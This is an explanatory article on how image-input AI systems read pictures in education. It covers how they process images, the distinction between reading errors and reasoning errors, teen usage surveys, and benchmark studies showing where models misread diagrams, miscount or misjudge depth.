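# AI systems that read pictures in education: accuracy, over-trust and checking by learners

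## What are image-input AI systems, and how are they used for learning?

An image-input AI system takes a picture, usually with some text, and answers in text. A pupil can photograph a page of algebra, a graph in a biology textbook, a circuit diagram or her own unfinished working, type a question such as "what did I do wrong?", and get a written reply within seconds. Researchers also call these systems multimodal models or vision-language models. Image generators produce pictures from text, and many chatbots now do both.

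In mathematics and science, the difficult part of a question is often a figure rather than the text beside it, so taking a photograph is a convenient way to ask for help. However, a system that works from a photograph can misread the question, in addition to making the reasoning errors that are possible with typed text.

Students were photographing homework for apps to solve years before chatbots could read pictures. With Photomath, released in 2014, the user pointed a phone at a printed equation, character-recognition software turned it into symbols, and a solver worked through the algebra by fixed rules. Chinese homework apps of the same period matched a photographed question against a large bank of stored questions and answers. Google Lens, a camera search tool from 2017, later added homework help. An equation solver like Photomath could not interpret a food web or a force diagram. In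 2023, OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a model that accepts pictures, Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini) began accepting them in July, and OpenAI opened picture input to paying ChatGPT users in the autumn. A single system could then take almost any picture and any question. But chatbots usually go straight to the answer, whereas Photomath displayed the equation it had recognised, so a user could spot a missing minus sign before looking at the solution.

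### How a picture becomes an answer

The system first cuts the picture into a grid of small square patches. In a widely copied design from 2020, a picture 224 pixels on each side becomes 196 patches, arranged in 14 rows of 14, each 16 pixels wide. Commercial systems take larger pictures and use more patches, but their makers publish few details. A neural network called the vision encoder then turns each patch into a long list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. Because the network also compares patches with one another, the list includes something of how the patch fits its surroundings. These lists end up in the same form that a language model uses for words.

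The language model therefore works on a single sequence of numbers that represent the patches and the words of the question. It computes which piece of a word is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. It produces both the explanation and the final result this way. The system does not have to list what the picture contains (for example, that a wire joins two points or that an axis runs from 0 to 50) before it answers, although a user can ask for such a list, and some newer systems crop and enlarge parts of the picture as they work. The answer depends on the patches, the wording of the question and the patterns learned in training, and the last two can sometimes outweigh the patches.

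### Reading errors and reasoning errors

A reading error is a mistake about what the picture shows, such as a wrong axis value or a wire in the wrong place. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 vision-language models questions about pupils' handwritten mathematics. In one example, a pupil had drawn 12 squares to stand for cups of red paint, but when asked how many there were, a model answered 9. Pupils who solved the problem correctly drew 9 squares, so the model's answer matched the expected drawing instead of the one it was shown.

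A system makes a reasoning error when it reads the picture correctly but then uses the wrong law or formula, or gets the arithmetic wrong. For example, resistors of 6 ohms and 3 ohms in parallel have a total resistance of 2 ohms, because 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. A system that correctly reports the resistors as parallel but simply adds them gets 9 ohms, which is a reasoning error. A system that misreads the resistors as being in series and applies the series rule correctly also gets 9 ohms, so a pupil can't tell the two errors apart from the final answer. When the system has misread the circuit, every step of its explanation follows from the one before, and the pupil has to go back to the diagram to find the fault.

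Real answers can contain both kinds of error. Lucy and colleagues gave four of their models an accurate written description of the pupil's work. The models then judged its correctness better, which suggests that misreading had caused some of their errors. Even so, they scored lower on these correctness questions than they did without help on other types of question, so better reading alone would not have closed the gap. To count errors in physics and similar subjects, researchers often use a concept inventory, a research-based multiple-choice test of whether students understand a subject's basic ideas. Many of its questions include a drawing.

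### Products and users

Learners in late 2026 mostly use these systems through products they already have. The research network EU Kids Online (2026) interviewed 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 European countries who had used generative AI at least occasionally. ChatGPT was by far the most common tool among them, followed by Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat. German-language research found a similar ranking. Glöckler, Feierabend and colleagues (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, reported that over 80% of 12- to 19-year-olds in Germany had used ChatGPT. Kaiser-Müller (2026), in *Neue Studie*, reported that 23% of the young people surveyed used Gemini, 11% used Copilot and 24% used ChatGPT every day.

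Some learners use these systems without really choosing to. Interviewees described My AI appearing in Snapchat after an update and Gemini's summaries appearing above their Google results. Similarly, a pupil who uses camera search, such as by pointing Google Lens at a worksheet, may get a written answer where she once got a list of links. Homework apps such as Photomath and Gauth emphasise the camera over conversation. Schools and tutoring organisations supply other products, including Google Classroom, which now includes Gemini, and Khanmigo, the tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy. Khanmigo runs on OpenAI's models, so a tutoring product may rely on another company's model to read pictures.

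Most of the teenagers in the European interviews used free versions, and a 13-year-old in Britain described being locked out after a few minutes of questions. Accuracy results for a company's strongest model may therefore not apply to the free version a pupil uses.

The share of learners who use AI depends heavily on age, country and the wording of the question. EU Kids Online surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries between April and November 2025. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, asked about AI chatbots for the first time in 2025, and the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* gives the averages. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) covers the United States, based on a survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents in the autumn of 2025. The newest figures come from the German JIM survey, which questioned 1,200 young people between May and July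 2026 and is reported in EconoTimes' *German Survey Finds 92% of Teenagers Have Used AI Applications* (2026).

| Learners | What the survey counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 9–10, Europe | Any generative AI in the past month | 45% | EU Kids Online |
| Aged 11–12, Europe | Same | 62% | EU Kids Online |
| Aged 13–14, Europe | Same | 78% | EU Kids Online |
| Aged 15–16, Europe | Same | 86% | EU Kids Online |
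| Aged 15, OECD countries | Chatbots to help them learn, weekly or more | 46% | OECD |
| Aged 13–17, United States | Chatbots for schoolwork, ever | 54% | Pew Research Center |
| Aged 12–19, Germany | Any AI application, ever | 92% | EconoTimes |

The European averages are probably a little high because they include an implausible Czech figure of 100% at every age. They also obscure large differences among the youngest children. In Ireland, 9% of 9- and 10-year-olds had used generative AI in the past month, compared with 70% in Italy. According to a later 19-country summary from the same network, EU Kids Online (2026), around two-thirds of 10- to 16-year-olds use AI tools regularly. In Germany, three-quarters of those who had tried AI had used it for homework or learning, or roughly 69% of everyone surveyed.

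The OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA report, finds that 14% of 15-year-olds never or almost never use AI for schoolwork, while about one in five use it almost daily. The share who never or almost never use it is almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

The American figures differ. Pew's is 54%. A survey by the research organisation RAND, summarised in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026), found that use for homework among middle school, high school and college students rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. LA School Report's *The End of Homework?* (2026) notes that the College Board, which runs the SAT, found 84% of high school students using AI for schoolwork in May 2025. Growth cannot explain the differences, because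 the highest figure is also one of the earliest. Definitions may explain part of them. Pew asked about chatbots, whereas Common Sense Media (2026), in its own survey of American teenagers, counted any website or app that "simulates human intelligence to solve problems" or does similar work, which would include photo solvers.

There is less evidence for universities. The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026) reports the figures in its title second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the school surveys.

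None of this shows how many learners send pictures. EU Kids Online offered children seven activities, such as writing essays and summarising texts, plus "something else". A child who had photographed a geometry problem would probably have ticked "something else", as 29% did. PISA's questions covered summarising, preliminary research, drafting and a general "to help me learn". The closest thing to a clue is a report in the China Youth Daily (中国青年报), *近九成中小学生用AI写过作业自从有了AI，家长更闹心了* (2026), which says that nearly nine in ten pupils in China have done homework with AI and nearly seven in ten often use it for mathematics. Fractions and diagrams are tedious to type, so many of those pupils presumably use the camera, but the report does not give a number.

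### Solving, explaining and judging

Learners use pictures in three ways, and what can go wrong differs between them.

Solving a photographed problem produces a definite answer, which a learner can often check by substituting it into the equation or looking in the back of the book. The larger danger may be that the learner does none of the work. In an Ipsos survey of 7,000 European pupils aged 12 to 17 (To Vima, 2026), 31% said they used AI to get fully completed answers to assignments, but the survey did not separate pictures from text. A more relevant study, led by Sina Rismanchian and also described by LA School Report, covered 3.2 million mathematics problems on the learning platform ALEKS over a decade. After ChatGPT's release, high school students spent 31% less time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on graph problems, which required them to work on the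 platform itself. A camera can get the graph into the chatbot, but the student still has to enter the answer by hand.

An explanation of a figure often has no final answer that the learner can check. In the Ipsos survey, 45% of pupils had AI explain concepts or terms, again without a separate count for pictures. If the system misreads the scale of a graph, the wrong value appears in an otherwise sensible paragraph, and a learner who asked because she could not read the graph is poorly equipped to notice the error.

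Judging a pupil's own work is harder for the system because the page may be untidy and the work may be wrong. The system has to report what the pupil wrote, even where a correct solution would look different, and the paint example shows how that can fail. If the system misses a mistake, the pupil is left believing that her method works, and if it reports a mistake she didn't make, she may abandon something she had understood. When a teacher uses the system to mark a whole class, the pupil may see only the result and not how the system read her page.

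### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a belief about a system, while reliance is acting on its answers, and a learner can do either without the other. A pupil with a deadline may copy an answer she doubts, and another may trust a chatbot completely but still check its answers because her teacher insists. EU Kids Online asked children in six countries why they used generative AI. Saving time and making tasks easier were among the most common reasons, and trusting AI more than other sources was among the least common. The question covered all uses, with or without pictures. Convenience seems to lead to a good deal of reliance, even without much trust.

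Over-trust means believing a system is more reliable than it is on the task at hand. The task matters because a pupil who has seen a chatbot do well on essays has learned very little about how well it does on circuit diagrams. Checking means testing an AI answer against something else, such as the picture, a calculation or a textbook, rather than rereading the explanation and finding it convincing.

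Whatever the learner believes, each answer ends in one of four ways.

| | Learner accepts the answer | Learner rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Justified reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified rejection |

Two measures follow from the table. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI answers that learners identify as wrong, and the false rejection rate is the share of right AI answers that they judge to be wrong. Suppose a class receives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the learners reject 10 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones. Their detection rate is 50% (10 out of 20) and their false rejection rate is 10% (8 out of 80). A learner who rejected every answer would have a detection rate of 100%, so a high detection rate is hard to interpret without the false rejection rate.

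Over-reliance can also mean letting the AI do work that the learner needed to do, a sense that the table leaves out. This can happen even when the learner accepts no errors. A pupil who photographs ten fraction problems and copies ten correct solutions has not practised fractions.

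## How often are their answers to questions with pictures wrong?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered more than nine in ten picture-based mathematics questions correctly, which is better than the human reference score, but it did worse than people at counting objects. It was the strongest of six systems that *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared on the same material from 55 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers.

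| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Other five systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.5–91.7 | 89.3 |
| Mathematics with pictures | 92.5 | 78.8–82.3 | 78.7 |
| Scientific reasoning with pictures | 86.8 | 80.5–82.3 | 88.6 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 57.6–67.5 | 87.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 82.0 |

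The table gives a fair idea of current error rates, but the human figures come from the benchmarks' own records, so different rows probably describe different people. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra got about one question in 13 wrong and the other five systems about one in five, so a learner's choice of system can more than double the number of errors.

Schoolwork for young children isn't necessarily easier for these systems. Counting is one of the first things children learn at school, but the best system got about one count in six wrong. The benchmarks tested counting in general rather than school worksheets.

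The microscopy score measures how well a system finds cell nuclei in images of tissue and labels each one by type, so it is not a percentage of questions answered correctly. It combines missed and mislabelled nuclei and is averaged over the cell types, so that rare types count as much as common ones. GPT-6 Astra could often outline a nucleus accurately but not name its type. A biology student who photographs a slide and asks which cells it contains is setting a similar task, but these scores don't show how well a system would explain a labelled drawing of a cell.

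Rasheed and colleagues ran each system at the strongest suitable reasoning setting, so these scores are probably close to the best a learner could get.

### Recent tests on physics questions

Researchers testing these systems on course questions have mostly chosen university physics, which has many diagrams and well-studied tests. Their papers take months to appear, so those from 2026 mostly describe models from late 2025.

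*A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (Syal, Prince and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on problems from a free physics textbook published by OpenStax. Together, the three systems got 96% right on 100 text-only problems, but 74% right on 44 problems with an essential graph, diagram or table. Gemini did best on these 44 problems at 89%, followed by ChatGPT at 70% and Claude at 64%.

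Accuracy was 22 percentage points lower on the picture problems, but the pictures may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contained different problems and were tested differently. For the text problems, the researchers used some models that specialise in reasoning, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the picture problems. They typed the text problems into the models' public websites with a prompt that a student might write, and marked the answers by hand. For the picture problems, they used a prompt that told the model to act as an expert professor and be concise, and an AI-based grader marked the answers.

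The wrong answers are better evidence that pictures caused much of the difficulty. Of the 34 wrong answers to picture problems, 17 were due only to misreading the figure, and the system got all 17 problems right after a researcher corrected its description of the figure. Another nine came from misunderstanding the problem, and eight combined several kinds of error.

Two studies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got very different results. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave it screenshots of questions from two concept inventories and ran each question 100 times. It answered 76% correctly on 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic mechanics, and 57% on 26 questions about electricity and magnetism. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*,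 gave it 15 university problems that can't be solved without the diagram. It earned 94% to 96% of the marks, depending on the subject, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro earned 96% to 100%.

Several differences could explain the gap. At Duke, the model had to reply with a single letter, whereas in London it wrote out a full solution. Because a language model generates each word from the words before it, writing out the steps can help it reach the right answer. The London researchers also gave credit for correct steps, as an examiner would, so a solution with a mistake could still earn most of its marks. They supplied the wording of each question as text, so the system only had to read the diagram. Finally, a concept inventory includes wrong options designed to tempt people with common misconceptions, which an ordinary exam problem does not have.

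The London conditions are closer to how a learner would use a chatbot, since few learners ask for only the letter of a multiple-choice answer. But 15 problems with three attempts each is a small sample, and the two studies' results range widely, from almost no lost marks to more than four wrong answers in ten.

Models may also have been trained on tests like the Force Concept Inventory, which dates from 1992 and whose questions and answers have been online for years. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a new 21-question test on relative motion that had never appeared online. Many of its questions include hand-drawn scenes. The researchers gave each of three models a screenshot of each question 30 times and asked it to describe the picture, then explain the physics, then choose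 a lettered answer.

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. All three models were right nearly every time on 11 of the questions. They can't have memorised those answers, so the good results on older tests probably reflect some real ability as well. The comparison between companies is less fair, because the Gemini models ran with reasoning on and GPT-5.2 without it. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 averaged 85% to 86%.

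Tufino and colleagues also read the descriptions that came with correct answers, and found that a model can misread a picture and still answer correctly, so accuracy figures can miss these errors. One question concerned the surface of a liquid in a container on a frictionless slope. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the drawing in 23 of 30 runs but chose the right option every time, because its mistake only affected one of the wrong options. A learner who wanted help understanding the drawing would usually have got a wrong description of it.

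### Asking again often gives the same wrong answer

In practice, these systems' errors are far from random. If a system with 76% accuracy had a 76% chance of being right on each question, asking three times and taking the majority answer would be a sensible precaution, because that answer would be right about 85% of the time.

In the Duke mechanics test, GPT-5.1 answered 11 of the 20 questions correctly in all 100 runs. On two others it chose the same wrong option every time, so a student could not have told these answers from the 11 correct ones by asking again. It was also never right on a third question, though its wrong answers varied. In the electricity and magnetism test, it answered 11 of the 26 questions correctly every time and two incorrectly every time, while its results on several others varied from run to run.

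A question from the relative motion test shows how such an error arises. Roberto sits on a bridge as Alice passes below on a boat and a drone flies straight across the river. The task is to compare the drone's speed in Alice's frame of reference with its speed in Roberto's. Because the drone's path is at right angles to the boat's, the drone is faster relative to Alice. For example, if the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, the drone's speed relative to Alice is √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres per second. Of the students, 84% got this right.

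GPT-5.2 answered the drone question wrong in all 30 runs because it misread the drone's path as running partly along the river. It chose "impossible to determine", which would be correct for such a path because the answer would depend on the actual speeds.

The same pattern appeared in an earlier and much larger study. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) submitted each question three times to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When all three answers were wrong, they were the same wrong option 53% of the time. Random guessing among four wrong options would produce three matching answers about 6% of the time.

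An average score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on any particular question. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% on the relative motion test, where it always got 16 questions right, got three wrong more often than not, and fell in between on the other two. Teachers' experience with common misconceptions is only a limited guide to which questions will cause trouble, because the students' wrong answers were more spread out than the models', and the wrong option that a model preferred was often not the one that students chose most.

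Rewording a question changes the answer more often than repeating it does, but the learner still has to work out which answer is right. In *Challenges for AI in Multimodal STEM Assessments*, de Chillaz, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) tried five ways of prompting a model with the same exam questions. At least one of the five produced the right answer for 75.5% of the questions, but the most common answer was right for only 58.5%.

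### Results from 2025

Those 201 exam questions, all with pictures, came from EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, and covered 11 subjects from astronomy to neuroscience. The university had records of answers from an average of 546 students per question. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, got 58.5% right, and the students got 62.7%. Where a question had several right options, a partly correct choice earned no credit.

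Kortemeyer and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 54 concept inventories, mostly in physics, covering 35 languages. It averaged 71% in English. Across all languages, it beat the published average for university students in 69% of the comparisons the researchers could make.

In *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) of Uppsala University tested 15 set-ups of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 102 questions from four physics inventories. Scores ranged from 21% to 76%, with GPT-4o at 43%.

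GPT-4o scored 43%, 59% and 71% in three studies from the same year. The most likely explanation is that the studies used different questions. Many questions in the 54 inventories had no picture, and others had one that the reader could ignore, whereas 100 of the 102 Uppsala questions depended on the picture.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. On the Uppsala questions, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 43% and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 76%. A claim that "AI gets 40% of exam questions with pictures wrong" probably describes a model that its maker has since replaced. The comparisons within each study are probably still more useful than the totals, because they show which kinds of question cause more errors.

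### Why the error rate varies

In the study by Kortemeyer and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly answered 81% of text-only questions, 79% of questions with a picture whose text already contained everything necessary, and only 49% of questions where the picture was essential. At EPFL, too, the model did worse when the picture was essential, while students did about equally well either way. Removing the inessential pictures slightly improved the model's results.

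Some tests with pictures are easier than they look because not every question needs its picture. Donaldson and colleagues found that five of the six questions with figures in one of their earlier question sets could be solved from the text alone. A learner can roughly tell whether a question needs its figure by covering the figure and checking whether the question still makes sense. If it doesn't, the AI system is more likely to answer wrongly.

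At EPFL, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 35% to 87% depending on the subject, while students' ranged from 52% to 73%. GPT-4o did well in astronomy and computer science and badly in chemistry, quantum physics, neuroscience and electromagnetism. Some subjects had very few questions (ten in chemistry and eight in biology), so a ranking of subjects would be unreliable.

Polverini and Gregorcic argue that accuracy depends less on the subject than on what a model must do to read the picture. In their tests, o3 scored 89% on graphs of motion but 46% on diagrams of light rays passing through lenses and mirrors, which require tracing paths and judging angles. Drawings in perspective caused much of the difficulty in the relative motion test. Pictures are not the only source of difficulty, since GPT-4o's lowest score in the 54 inventories was 35% on laboratory skills, which cover collecting and analysing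 data.

GPT-4o's score on the Force Concept Inventory varied widely when only the language in the screenshots changed. It scored 74% in Portuguese and Polish, 22% in Tamil and 20% in Punjabi. Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 20%. English was the best language for 27 of the 36 inventories available in English and at least one other language, although Finnish and French came close. Kortemeyer and colleagues could not judge the quality of most translations, and a poor translation would lower the score. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but results in English may not apply to pupils taught in Punjabi.

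A single word in a question can also affect accuracy. The English version of one relative motion question used the term "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity, and GPT-5.2 got the question wrong in 97% of runs. After the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the model was right in 80% of runs.

**Reasoning time.** Many current models can write long intermediate working before they answer, and the user or the company can often set how much. Tufino and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-5.2 at three of these settings. The table shows the percentage of 30 runs that were correct for five of the harder questions.

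| Question | Main error with reasoning off | Off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in free fall | Reasoning | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Motion in orbit | Reasoning | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope | Reading | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| Liquid on a slope with friction | Reading | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| Drone and boat | Reading | 0% | 7% | 13% |

More reasoning nearly eliminated the errors in physics. With one exception, it helped much less when the model had misread the picture. On the problem about a slope with friction, the highest reasoning setting did worse than the medium one. A "thinking" mode is therefore worth using, but learners can't rely on it to correct an answer based on a misread diagram.

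Rasheed and colleagues found that raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort could multiply the cost by up to 13, sometimes for only a small improvement. Letting the model use tools often added little to the cost. For example, it could count objects by first pointing to each one and then counting the points. Companies have a reason to limit the expensive settings, particularly for users who don't pay.

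**Model version and price.** More expensive models do not always make fewer errors. In the Uppsala study, Claude Opus 4 scored 57% and cost $4.54 for one pass through the 102 questions, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 54% for about 10 cents. Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter of Google's two models in the relative motion test, matched or beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro on every question.

Updates can make a chatbot more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others. Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Tufino and colleagues had tested less than four months after releasing it. When they tested its successor, accuracy on one question rose from 13% to 100%, but on the drone question it fell from 40% to 17%. They had also changed some settings, so the new model may not be the only cause. Still, a teacher who tries out a worksheet on a chatbot in September can't count on getting the same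 answers in January.

The researchers at Duke, Uppsala and Trento used screenshots, as did Kortemeyer and colleagues. A phone photograph of a worksheet can be tilted, blurred or in shadow, and may include a neighbouring question. These problems can only make the picture harder to read, so the error rate in everyday use may well be higher than in these tests.

### Free versions

For the free versions that most of the teenagers in the EU Kids Online interviews used, the evidence is thinner and older.

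In *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2024) counted GPT-4o among the freely available chatbots, and de Chillaz and colleagues chose it partly because students could use it for free. The 2025 scores of 43% to 71% are therefore a rough guide to what a student without a subscription could have got at the time.

By late 2025, the gap between older or lighter models and the newest ones had become fairly small on some tasks. On the London problems, GPT-4o earned 81% to 87% of the marks, depending on the subject, the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 83% to 95%, and the two newest models earned 94% to 100%. Some of the lost marks came from a single diagram of a block on a slope with a horizontal force acting on it. Both older models sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, which made the rest of the solution wrong.

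"Free" can also mean a model that anyone can download and run, which might appeal to a school that wants to keep pupils' data on its own computers. Polverini and Gregorcic tested two such models from Google's Gemma family in 2025. The models scored 21% and 36%, and the researchers judged them unsuitable for students to use on physics tasks with pictures.

The free version of ChatGPT has changed again since these tests. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* reported that free accounts had limited access to GPT-5.5 Instant and that picture uploads might have separate limits. Dupple's *ChatGPT for Students in 2026* (2026), a commercial guide, reported that by November free accounts ran on GPT-6 Luna with limited uploads, while subscribers at $20 a month got GPT-6 with adjustable thinking time. None of the accuracy studies above tested either of the free models. GPT-6 Luna may read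 diagrams well, as Gemini 3 Flash did, but GPT-6 Astra's scores at its strongest setting can't show that.

A free product may accept a picture it can't read. *Performance of 5 AI Models on United States Medical Licensing Examination* included the public version of the chatbot DeepSeek. DeepSeek allowed users to upload images but could not interpret them, with or without accompanying text, and it came last overall largely for that reason. Later versions may have fixed this. To check a particular app, a learner can upload a simple graph with no typed explanation and ask for two or three values she already knows.

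## Why do they misread pictures, and why does the explanation still convince?

Some reading errors start in the vision encoder, which can lose details before they reach the language model. In other cases, the language model receives the details but doesn't use them in its answer. Either way, the explanation can be logical but describe a different graph or circuit from the one in the picture.

Most of the 2026 perception tests used photographs, puzzles and computer-drawn scenes instead of schoolwork, so they are more useful for understanding why errors happen than for predicting how often a learner will see one.

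### Small details get lost

One photograph in *ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, contains a shoe with four white stripes, which a person can easily count. The photograph is 1,152 pixels wide, but the shoe takes up only 63 of them, and the stripes fell across just two of the blocks that the AI system turned into lists of numbers. The system answered that there were three. When the team enlarged the whole photograph to four times its width and height, the stripes covered eight blocks and the system answered four. Enlarging a photograph adds no new information, so the original already contained enough detail to count the stripes.

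The team also measured how much detail survives in the encoder of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which divides a picture into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. If a pattern repeated more often than about every 42 pixels, a simple decoder could recover less than half of it from the encoder's output. In many photographs, the lines on graph paper are closer together than that. If an A4 page fills a picture 1,000 pixels wide, millimetre lines are about 5 pixels apart, so six or seven fall in one block. Such a system could probably read the numbers beside the axis but would struggle to tell which line a point was on.

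Many systems also shrink large pictures to reduce computation, which removes more detail. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, studied this and similar effects, mostly in older models that anyone can download. Accuracy fell by 5% to 18% when they added white space to make images long and narrow without changing their content. Enlarging the pictures slightly helped several models, but enlarging them further made results worse.

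The AllSpark Team chose a suitable size for each picture, which raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points on average across 29 benchmarks. So lost detail matters a lot for some pictures, but it probably isn't the main cause of errors overall.

### Counting and following lines

In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models 85 problems that a person solves by looking back at the picture several times, such as following a rope through its crossings. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per problem. The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. When the models had to list in order the items a line passed, they usually went wrong at the first or second step, and none completed a route. When they had to count items, they tended to undercount, and they missed a larger share as the number of items grew.

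Zhang and colleagues chose pictures that are hard to describe in words, so most school diagrams should be easier. More reasoning helped very little. Setting GPT-5.5 to its maximum reasoning effort instead of none raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost. Models did better when they could write and run their own image-processing code. Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6% this way, but it took about 14 minutes per problem and still failed most tasks that involved following a route.

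The AllSpark Team found a possible reason for the undercounting. They placed 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip that the encoder divided into ten blocks. With fewer than ten shapes, the model gave the right number at least 93% of the time. With exactly ten it was right 27% of the time, and with more than ten it was never right. Yet a simple classifier could read the correct number from the encoder's output every time, so the information had reached the language model. As the model counted, its attention (the weight it gives to each part of the picture) moved roughly one block per number. When several shapes shared a block, it seems to have reached the last block before it had counted every shape. A pupil who asks a model to find the area under a curve by counting squares is setting it a similar task.

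Tracing is also difficult in photographs of real objects. In *TRACE* (2026), which presents a specialised system for following cables, ChatGPT 5.2 was good at picking out cables of a single colour but could not reliably follow them through crossings and clutter. A photograph of a student's circuit board with a dozen crossing wires presents much the same problem.

### Depth in a flat picture

In a photograph, a near object looks larger than a distant one of the same size. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested whether models allow for this, using computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. In one scene, a pink cube 1.12 units wide could pass through a gap of 1.85 units between two other objects, but the cube is closer to the camera, so it is 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap is only 60. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit. All three answered correctly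 when Dan gave them an overhead map of the same scene.

On questions of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the flat picture suggested the correct answer and 61% when the picture suggested the wrong one. When given the coordinates of each object and an exact definition of terms such as "between", the three models answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. They could do the geometry but often failed to work out the layout from the picture.

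These results come from a low reasoning setting. A higher setting helped Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 with the questions about gaps but didn't solve the problem. When Dan asked the models to draw the scenes from above, Opus 5.5 corrected for distance about as well as people do in real scenes, though people don't judge depth perfectly either. GPT-5.5's maps were close to copies of the flat picture.

Learners are most likely to run into this problem when they photograph apparatus at an angle, because a wire can appear to touch a terminal that it passes above. The same problem may help explain why perspective drawings caused so much trouble in the relative motion test.

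### Expectation fills in the picture

A system can also report what similar pictures usually contain instead of what this one shows. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair was normal, and the other had an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. When asked to count that part, the models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors on the altered pictures gave the usual number. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, even though they saw each one for only a few seconds.

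The models did worse with missing parts than with extra ones. When an animal was missing a leg, they still gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when a part had been added. Many school questions depend on something missing, such as a force that a diagram omits or the gap left by an open switch in a circuit. The test didn't include diagrams like these, but a system that defaults to a complete circuit could plausibly overlook the gap.

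Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic numbers of parts raised their accuracy by only 4.3 points. Alzahrani and colleagues tried reasoning mode on four of the models, and it raised accuracy by 3.8 points. They also found that the models' attention to the relevant part of the picture was weaker when they gave the usual number of parts, although the models contained some of the evidence for the right answer.

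The same thing happens with text. In *HumanSightBench*, by Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), a speech bubble contains the meaningless word "cirto". Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, each tried three times to copy it, and all 12 answers were "Grito", Spanish for "shout". The model that answered 9 when a pupil had drawn 12 squares of paint may have made a similar substitution.

### Which weaknesses have newer models reduced?

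Su and colleagues tested eight models on 2,876 questions about pictures that people find easy. Two of the models came from OpenAI, and the newer one, GPT-6 Astra, did better than the older one on every type of question in the table.

| Task | Number of questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following lines | 25 | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Reading charts | 475 | 55.8% | 78.7% |
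| Judging directions from another viewpoint | 108 | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Recognising the content of text | 137 | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 27.5% |

The biggest improvement was in following lines, with 21 correct answers instead of 7, though there were only 25 questions. Counting improved much less.

Su and colleagues removed questions that models found easy, so these percentages are not ordinary error rates. This is why GPT-6 Astra scored only 27.5% on counting here but 82.7 on the broader set of benchmarks. But they also counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right, which is more generous than scoring the single answer a learner would see. They don't name the models they used to remove easy questions. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, its scores would be artificially low and the improvement would look larger than it was.

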